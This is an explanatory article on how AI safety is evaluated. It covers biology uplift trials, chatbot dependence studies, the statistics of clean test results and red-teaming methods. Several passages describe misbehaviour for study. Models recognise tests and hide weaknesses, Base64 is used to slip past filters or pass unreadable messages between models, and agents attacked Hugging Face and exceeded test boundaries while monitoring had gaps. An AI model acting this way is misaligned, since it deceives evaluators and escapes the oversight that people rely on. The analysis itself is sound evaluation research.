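For example, a novice might notice a problem 60 per cent of the time, describe it well enough 60 per cent of the time, receive correct advice 80 per cent of the time and follow it properly 50 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, the novice solves about 14 per cent of problems. A model that always gave correct advice would raise that only to 18 per cent, unless it also helped with the other steps.

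The participants' behaviour suggests they had trouble using the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model identify what was wrong. Heavier users of AI did no better at cell culture than lighter users. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment.

The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used conversations and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what happened in the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces of DNA, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task. The success rate at the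 bench could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, instead of the 21 per cent (12 in 56) that had made poor laboratory skills look like the main obstacle.

Choosing the pieces required only a computer, so a better model could have helped a lot. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with badly written prompts. They expect new trials could find more uplift. However, the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have reached 41 per cent even with perfect advice.

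Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support. More than half of the people without AI kept cells alive for the required period, far more than the researchers had expected, though completing the whole sequence was much harder.

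AI makes a clearer difference when the task takes place entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet, on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them.

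The critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so the novices with AI were still wrong most of the time. An increase of about 12 percentage points is large but sounds less dramatic than "4.16 times". The study was also less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten of the participants answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order.

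### Trials with newer models

The laboratory trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times. Evidence on newer models comes mostly from smaller or less realistic trials.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reviewers scored the plans against 14 things that a workable plan should contain, but nobody carried them out. The trial compared Reflection's new model with Kimi K3, which people could already use. This design suits a developer that wants to know whether a release would add to the existing danger, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with the internet. The study was small and its results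 were not statistically significant. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a piece of AI training software run faster, with eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot shows that a newer model can substantially improve what people achieve, at least in programming. It is weak evidence about biology, where a newer model doesn't make cells grow faster.

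### Loneliness and emotional dependence

Red teamers have a harder time testing for harm from ordinary use than for misuse, because there may be no forbidden answer to elicit. A tester could find that a chatbot encourages a user to rely on it, but could not tell whether the user is lonelier a month later.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

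The voice versions at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

The last finding has attracted the most concern, but it doesn't come from the randomised part of the trial. Researchers randomly assigned each participant a voice and subject, while participants largely decided how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

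A much larger study from November 2026 has the same difficulty. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

A link between chatbot use and loneliness can arise without AI making anyone lonely. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones try a companion chatbot, as do a quarter of the other 800. Of the 300 users, 100 (33 per cent) are lonely, compared with 100 (14 per cent) of the 700 non-users. Loneliness is more than twice as common among users, even though all 200 were lonely before anyone used the chatbot.

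The survey is better evidence of how many young people might be affected, which a trial of volunteers can't show. To find out whether companion chatbots cause loneliness, researchers would have to randomise access or follow the same people from before they started using one.

### Conversation logs and incident records

Conversation logs can show why a trial had the results it did. Rodriguez and colleagues could not have learned from the laboratory trial's success rates alone that the models were recommending the wrong materials. They could check because the participants had agreed to let researchers record their conversations and searches.

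AI companies hold the logs of ordinary users' conversations. A company could use software to search millions of conversations for signs of dependence, then ask some of the users who showed them how they were doing. Outside researchers need the company to give them access. Privacy is a good reason for the company to be careful about this, but it also has a commercial interest in what the researchers find. Even with complete access, researchers couldn't see from the logs whether a user followed the AI's advice or called a friend afterwards.

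Incident records collect harms that people have reported. Weidinger and colleagues name two collections, the AI Incident Database and one kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Like external red teaming, these records are good at revealing unexpected problems but poor at measuring how common they are. If reports of one kind of harm double while the number of users quadruples, the risk per user may have halved. Journalists may also report the first cases of a new harm and ignore later ones. Unlike a red teamer's transcript, an incident report provides evidence that a failure affected someone outside a test.

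### Slow, indirect and too small

In a METR article (2026), one of the laboratory trial's senior authors describes how hard it is to fit such work around product releases. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A company typically has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

Money was a smaller obstacle than time. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The article proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model it controls, but not on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

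Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use proxies. In the laboratory trial, volunteers did separate tasks with a harmless virus in a laboratory that was already equipped. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials and connect the steps, which would be harder. But they could study at home, ask other people for help and take longer than eight weeks, which the trial didn't allow. The proxy could therefore make the danger look larger or smaller than it is.

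The choice of participants adds to this uncertainty. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that uplift may depend on what people already know, and that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields. A trial of novices gives little evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist who wants to learn virology, and experts are harder to recruit.

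Small trials also miss modest effects. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. An 80 per cent chance would have required more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold for new claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. That would reduce false positives, but a trial would need about 70 per cent more participants to keep the same chance of detecting an effect.

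Small effects can matter when many people use a product. If a chatbot caused serious dependence in one user in a thousand, there would be 100,000 cases among 100 million users. A trial of 981 people would contain about one case, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

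## What a clean test result proves

All five methods can miss failures, as when a trial is too small to reveal a rare harm. One reproducible failure proves that a chatbot can fail, but a chatbot that gets through a thousand conversations without failing may still fail once in 2,000, or on a question nobody asked. How much a clean result proves depends on how many tests the testers ran, how they chose them, and how likely those tests were to expose a failure if the system had one.

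### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot fails at an unknown rate *p*. Testers draw *n* conversations at random from its real use and none of them fails. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. Statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

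The last step works because the natural logarithm ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result, which statisticians call the rule of three, is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent. If people use the chatbot a million times a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a day would take three million clean trials.

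*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to public benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57 per cent. The table shows the chance that a model with a known failure rate would pass with no failures.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
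|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | About 0 | About 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | About 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Benchmarks of ordinary size are therefore good at ruling out common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. Kaur defends their use for common failures. A clean run on 520 requests multiplies the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent by about 14. For rates of 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, the same run multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by only 1.3.

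Readers can't do this calculation without knowing the number of tests. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents and found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object that "zero is not a rate", citing a result of 0.0 per cent in the GPT-6 Astra system card as an example of how developers report rare failures.

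The rule also assumes that trials are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each template has 25 versions and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 requests carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57 per cent to roughly 2 per cent.

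### Why the rule does not fit a red team

Red teamers choose inputs to cause failures, so their attempts are not a random sample. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each based on the last, has run only one trial. Dividing three by the number of messages would therefore not give a valid upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary users or for the next attacker.

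A failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the same campaign would probably have broken a weak system. Let *w* be the chance that it breaks a weak system and *s* the chance that it breaks an acceptably strong one. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is weak by

(1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

Suppose a system is equally likely to be weak or strong before testing. If a campaign breaks 90 per cent of weak systems (*w*) and 10 per cent of strong ones (*s*), a failure to break in reduces the chance that the system is weak from 50 to 10 per cent. If *s* is 85 per cent instead, the chance falls only to 40 per cent. The success rate against weak systems is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show on its own how strongly a failed campaign suggests that a system is strong.

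A developer can estimate *w* by running the campaign on a model with a known weakness, much as Anthropic tested its red teaming agent on implanted faults. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Estimating *s* is harder because someone must first decide which systems are acceptably strong.

Another approach is to measure how long a system withstands attack. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts the strategies an attacker tries before the first jailbreak. If the attacker runs out of budget first, the study records that the system survived that many strategies and makes no assumption about what would have happened next. Medical researchers use the same method for patients who leave a trial early.

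In one example, four teams attack a safeguard. Two break it, after 6 and 20 hours, and two give up, after 10 and 40 hours. Three of the four teams work past hour 6 without breaking the safeguard. Two are still working at hour 20, when one of them breaks it. The estimated chance that the safeguard lasts more than 20 hours is therefore ¾ × ½, or 37.5 per cent. Counting the team that gave up after 10 hours as a success for the safeguard would raise the estimate to 50 per cent.

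Even a long record of clean tests applies only to the attacks people have tried. Davies and colleagues broke safeguards that had survived thousands of hours of human red teaming.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success on each of 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success per attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. To keep that figure below 5 per cent, the developer would have to reduce *p* to about 0.05 per cent, and would need almost 6,000 clean random trials to show that it had.

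The formula works only if every attempt has the same chance of success. One chatbot might fail 1 per cent of the time on every request, while another always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. A benchmark that asks each question once would score them about the same. But someone who repeats a single randomly chosen request 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one failure from the first chatbot and a 1 per cent chance from the second.

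Evaluators can find harmful answers that a single attempt misses by asking each question many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five small models, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 varied answers, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6 per cent with one answer per request but 63.9 per cent with 10,000, so the single-answer test would have missed the difference between the two models. Some of the increase may come from the automated judge's false positives, which add up over 10,000 answers.

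### Estimating what two methods both missed

The overlap between two methods' findings on the same system can help estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some frogs, release them, and later check how many frogs in a second catch have marks. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed estimating the number of security flaws the same way, by having three or more independent teams test the same software.

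Suppose people find 40 distinct flaws in a chatbot and software finds 60, with 12 in common. People found 12 of the software's 60, or 20 per cent. If they also found 20 per cent of all the flaws, their 40 imply a total of 200:

estimated total = 40 × 60 ÷ 12 = 200

Together, the two methods found 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 flaws, so an estimated 112 remain. A standard correction for small samples adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives an estimated total of about 191 flaws.

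The same calculation works for the study in which people searched ordinary software for flaws with or without a language model. One group found 104 flaws and the other found 62, with 46 in common. This gives an estimated total of about 140 flaws, or about 20 more than the two groups found between them.

These estimates assume that the system does not change between the searches, that both teams recognise when they have found the same flaw, and that every finding is real. They also assume that the searches are independent, meaning that a flaw found by one method is as likely as any other flaw to be found by the second. The table shows what happens when the searches are not independent. In every row, people find 40 flaws and software finds 60.

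| What is true of the system | Flaws in common | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw is equally easy to find | 12 | 200 | 200 |
| There are 100 more flaws that neither method can find | 12 | 200 | 300 |
| Half the flaws are easy for both methods and half are hard for both | 18 | 133 | 200 |
| Half the flaws are easy for people and half are easy for software | 6 | 400 | 200 |

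In the second row, the extra flaws might appear only in a language that neither the people nor the attacking model knows. The counts are the same as in the first row, so no analysis of them could reveal the difference. In the third row, 18 flaws are so easy to find that both methods find them, which makes the searches look more thorough than they were. Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. People and software may share many blind spots if the same company briefs the people and configures the software.

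Methods that specialise in finding different things cause the opposite error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count the citations in a text by two methods, one looking for labels and the other for names. Authors tend to use one or the other, so the two methods found few of the same citations and the estimate was too high. False findings also inflate the estimate. If 20 of the 60 flaws reported in the software were mistakes, the estimate in the example should have been 133.

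Few researchers have used capture-recapture on AI systems, and those who did in 2026 mostly counted something other than a model's safety failures. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used it to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log. He knew the true number because a separate program counted them. When he compared the activity logs with a record of what the agent had changed by the end of the run, his 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, after he excluded another 23 because of technical problems. When he used two activity logs and no record of the changes, the interval contained the true number in only 10 runs.

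The same outages affected both activity logs, so they failed together. Their overlap made them look nearly complete, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. In separate simulations, Theodoro made the logs slightly more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final record. This made the intervals much less reliable but hardly any wider, so an auditor would have had no warning. A developer choosing two methods should therefore pick ones that fail for different reasons.

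### The chance that the next finding is new

The number of remaining flaws matters less to users than how often users encounter one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu put fewer people at risk than one on the sign-in screen.

A method that Alan Turing developed while breaking the Enigma code, and I. J. Good later published, estimates the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind:

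chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total findings

This works because a finding removed at random from the record and then put back would look new only if it was the only one of its kind. The share of such findings is the number of kinds seen once divided by the total number of findings.

Suppose users report 500 failures, and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 30 ÷ 500, or 6 per cent. If one use in 1,000 ends in a failure, about 60 uses in a million will produce a kind of failure nobody has recorded.

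The estimate can be far off when the sample is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of error that holds whatever the mix of kinds. With 500 findings, the true chance is within 23 percentage points of the estimate 95 per cent of the time, so if the estimate is 6 per cent, the true chance could be as high as 29 per cent. With 10,000 findings, the margin is 5 points.

The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3 per cent and the average true value was 27.7 per cent. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 per cent of individual tests.

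The result also depends on who produces the findings. User reports help predict what other users will encounter, while a red team's successful attacks help predict what that team would find next. A list with one entry per flaw can't be used, because every kind of flaw appears on it only once.

Clean tests can also provide information if testers record what the system did. *STADS* (2018) applied the method to automated software testing by counting kinds of program behaviour instead of errors. It shows that the method can set an upper limit on the chance of an undiscovered error even when no test has produced one. If the last thousand tests kept producing new behaviour, the search has probably not gone far enough.

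False findings make it harder to know when to stop searching because they tend to appear only once. Snyk (2026), a security company, had AI models scan the same code repeatedly for flaws. Of the 161 reported flaws missing from its reference list, 80 appeared in only one of five identical scans. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) shows that when enough findings are false, a rule to stop searching once new kinds of finding become rare may never take effect. An automated judge with a steady rate of false positives could cause the same problem in red teaming.

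Researchers have applied Good and Turing's method to AI more often than capture-recapture, but seldom to safety. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies it to facts in training data, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies it to knowledge that a model has but hasn't shown. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a machine learning system will encounter conditions that its data barely covers, and says that researchers have seldom connected such estimates to deployment risks.

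### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model that refuses every request in a test may still be more likely to fail on some of them than on others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used those differences to predict failures. They measured each test request's chance of producing a harmful output, then extended the trend among the ten highest chances to a larger number of requests.

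Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests works one time in 10^6, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works one time in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the assumed trend, it would fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, so the most dangerous of 10,000 would work about one time in 460, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about one time in 60.

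Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. Their method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 100 failures a day could mean anything from 10 to 1,000, but a clean test of 900 requests would have given no forecast.

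Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes less work than judging full answers. In a smaller test on full answers, the forecasts were right in 75 per cent of cases about whether the worst request would work more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. Real attackers change their requests in response to the model, and the forecasts don't account for that.

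Other researchers estimate how often a rare failure occurs by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internals so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20 per cent of the time, and each is 1,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.02 per cent. The method needed between a twentieth and a tenth as many samples as direct counting.

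Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model responds harmfully. They estimated that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia 0.02 per cent of the time, and to a paraphrase with the same meaning 45 per cent of the time. A precise failure rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, though their estimates for a sample of wordings did predict the highest risk among the remaining wordings fairly well.

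In *Predicting rare LLM failures* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of itself, measure the failure rate at several blend strengths, and extrapolate to estimate the original model's failure rate. They suggest applying the same procedure to a whole red teaming pipeline to estimate how often it would find a failure.

Reichherzer and colleagues refined this approach to require judging only about 1,000 answers from one altered version. Of the 41 estimates they compared with direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three, including some for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. The largest errors were about eight times too low and five times too high. Weighting the answers as Angell and colleagues do often gave more accurate estimates, but one was about 77 times too low because the altered model had failed in different ways from the real one.

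The evidence covers one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code. The method also needs the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to each possible next word. Developers and anyone with an open-weight model have these, but an external red team that can only chat with the product doesn't, so it would need the developer's help to estimate a rare failure rate this way.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

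These estimates all assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Some models can tell when they are being tested. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that an intelligent system might deliberately avoid catastrophic behaviour when it suspects it is in training.

Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper limit on its failure rate is then 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, which allows for up to 10,000 failures a day if the model is used a million times a day. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit. An evaluator can't easily tell which case applies, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

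Using several methods doesn't help if the model recognises them all and hides its weakness, because every method will miss the weakness and comparing their results won't reveal it. Trying out a red-teaming campaign on a model with a known weakness can also mislead, because that model may not hide its weakness as the model being evaluated does. Forecasts fail too, since they start from probabilities measured in tests. An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding a weakness needs evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model, such as records of what it did in ordinary use or a study of its internal workings.

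## Matching the method to the risk

A clean result from one method proves little, so developers usually combine several and often use the findings from one in another. Most often, external red teamers find a failure and engineers build a repeatable test for it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this partly to save money. Red teamers supply the prompts for the test and help decide what counts as a bad answer.

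### Three findings that became tests

Red teamers heard GPT-4o answer in a user's own voice, a problem that none of OpenAI's tests would have caught. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company had converted its written safety tests to speech, fed them to the model and, in most cases, scored only the words of the reply, so the wrong voice would not have affected those scores.

In response, OpenAI trained the model on examples that used only the preset voices, and built a classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks and cuts it off if the voice doesn't match. OpenAI then built a repeatable test from other preset voices, recordings of people, and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Of the English conversations it flagged, 96 per cent contained one. The model can still use the wrong voice, so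 users depend on the classifier to stop it.

The 96 per cent figure doesn't apply to real use, where wrong voices are much rarer than in the test. If half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, the classifier stopped about 4 per cent of the normal ones. At that rate, if the model used a wrong voice in one in 1,000 conversations in real use, the classifier would stop about 42 normal conversations for each one with a wrong voice.

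With DALL-E 3, open-ended red teaming exposed weak protection against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. ChatGPT rewrites each user request before passing it to the image generator, so OpenAI could add protection at that step. For some of the problem areas, OpenAI used the red teamers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether ChatGPT refused each bad request or rewrote it into an acceptable one. The test covered only the text sent to the image generator, so OpenAI also needed classifiers that examine the images.

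GPT-4's red teamers found that the model could read and write text in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The encoded text looks like gibberish, so a filter that searches for dangerous words would miss them. OpenAI then tested whether two models could use this skill to pass each other messages that a person couldn't easily read. One model had to encrypt or compress a piece of text, and the other had to recover it. Ahmad and colleagues mention better measurement as a result of this work, but no safeguard.

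### What a fixed test leaves out

A test built from a red-team finding covers only the part that engineers know how to score. GPT-4o's red teamers noticed that the model sometimes spoke foreign languages with a non-native accent, which a classifier that only compares voices would not flag. They also saw signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour. OpenAI warns that its computer-generated test speech may not capture noise or people talking over each other, so a good score on that speech is weak evidence that the model would behave safely on a call from a busy street.

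Red team material can also become too easy while real failures continue. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports scores for successive versions of a classifier that detects sexual images. The score is the chance, in per cent, that the classifier ranks a random sexual image above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. The first version scored 98.4 on red team images but only 63.7 on images from the product's early users. After OpenAI cleaned up the training labels and added pictures in which only a small area was offensive, the scores rose to 98.8 and 85.1 respectively. The red team score alone would have shown almost no room for improvement at the start and almost no progress afterwards.

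The tests for images of public figures show a similar gap. OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 requests for such images. An early version of DALL-E 3 produced public figures in 2.5 per cent of the images, and the launch version in none. OpenAI then tried 500 requests from early users that had previously been likely to produce public figures. These were less explicit than GPT-4's, and about 0.7 per cent still produced one. That is only three or four requests, so the difference from zero could be chance. But the GPT-4 requests alone would have suggested that the problem was gone.

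Developers can limit these losses by keeping the original conversations and the testers' notes, updating the test with real requests, and asking people to attack the system again after each major change.

### The five methods compared

The ratings below assume that competent people carry out each method with the access it normally involves.

| | External red teaming | Automated red teaming | Safety benchmark | Third-party audit | Impact research |
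|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finds unknown harms** | Good: testers can follow up anything odd | Fair: tries many variations, but the judge looks for set failures | Poor: the builders chose the tasks in advance | Fair: records can reveal problems nobody asked about | Good: users run into things testers never imagined |
| **Gives a rate** | Poor: testers choose inputs that they expect to fail | Fair: the rate holds for one attacker and one judge | Good: but only for the tasks in the set | Poor: the result is usually a judgement | Good: if the sample is large and representative |
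| **Compares systems** | Poor: teams, time and access differ | Fair: works if the attacker and budget stay the same | Good: every system gets the same tasks | Poor: companies grant different access | Fair: models may change before a trial ends |
| **Reaches company practice** | Poor: most testers see only the product | Poor: the software attacks a model or product | Poor: a score contains nothing about staff or procedures | Good: auditors can read records and interview staff | Poor: the subjects are users |
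| **Shows real-world effect** | Poor: experts can only estimate it | Poor: simulated users can't be harmed | Poor: a bad answer may harm nobody | Fair: auditors can check incident records | Good: researchers measure what happens to people |
| **Cost and speed** | Expensive: weeks of specialists' time | Cheap per attack: days, once the tools exist | Cheapest to repeat: hours to days | Expensive: weeks or months, plus talks about access | Slowest: months, sometimes over a year |

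Some projects exceed these ratings. External red teamers can learn a lot about company practice if the developer lets them attack its internal monitors. An audit can produce a rate if the auditor draws a random sample of records. But a developer can't count on either result without arranging for it in advance.

### Biological misuse

When models knew little biology, a short test could settle a developer's claim that its chatbot gave a novice no meaningful help in making a pathogen, without a laboratory trial. For example, red teamers asked DALL-E 3 for diagrams and visual instructions connected with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They found minimal risk, partly because the pictures were scientifically wrong.

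Benchmarks still help identify models that lack the knowledge to be dangerous. Leading models now have that knowledge, so their developers have to show either that it is of little practical use or that safeguards keep it from people who would misuse it.

Impact research studies how useful a model is in practice. For GPT-4o, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a special version that didn't refuse. The questions covered every stage from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. Participants only wrote answers, though, and the 2025 laboratory trial with novices showed how much can go wrong between a good answer and a finished experiment.

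The other methods test the safeguards. Automated red teaming can show how many phrasings get past the filter, and an auditor can check that the filter runs in every version of the product. External red teamers skilled in both biology and jailbreaking can look for a way through all the protections and judge whether the output is useful.

For a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, external red teaming should carry the most weight in the release decision. Laboratory trials are better evidence of danger, but they take too long to inform a decision about a single model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the most important evidence for these models is how capable they become when testers train them for harmful use. Outside experts should review that experiment, and laboratory trials should show how much danger the capability poses.

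### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

Early testers of GPT-4o, including red teamers and OpenAI's own staff, sometimes spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One remark was "This is our last day together". OpenAI considered these cases benign but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. Red teaming helped identify this question but could not answer it, because a tester who talks to a chatbot for a few weeks as part of a job is a poor stand-in for a lonely person who talks to it every night.

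Automated red teaming can produce thousands of long conversations with simulated users and count how often the chatbot discourages them from seeing friends. A benchmark can test every model on the same situations. Both help catch manipulative replies before release, but neither involves real people who could become dependent on the chatbot. An auditor could find out whether the company rewards its models for keeping people talking, and whether anyone acts on warning signs in usage data.

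Impact research is by far the most important method for studying whether a model changes users' opinions or makes them dependent on it. Some effects appear quickly enough to measure before release. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness on more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races, and asked for their opinions again a week later. A conversation with the model shifted opinions 65 per cent as much as a conversation with a person. Dependence may take months to develop, so developers need to start with a randomised trial of a few weeks and keep following users after release. Developers who wait for a red team to find a forbidden answer before they study dependence may never study it.

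### An agent acting against its developer's wishes

The third risk can cause harm before a product exists. In 2026, after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research environments where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually restored the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused development work over safety concerns.

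Benchmarks show whether an agent could break out of its test environment. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. This was a good reason to tighten security, but it did not show whether Astra would attack anything without being told to.

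Automated red teaming can place an agent in many tempting situations, though a capable agent may recognise them as tests. OpenAI is also investing in using its models to continuously attack its own research environment. External red teamers can stage the same kind of attack if the company gives them access, but they have to contain the agent during the test. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that two outside testing partners had seen model activity go beyond the intended boundaries of their tests.

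The most important evidence is in the company's own records. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on its largest training runs, which it thought were the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. An auditor with a list of runs and monitors could have seen this gap, which testing the finished product could not have revealed. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models. This monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

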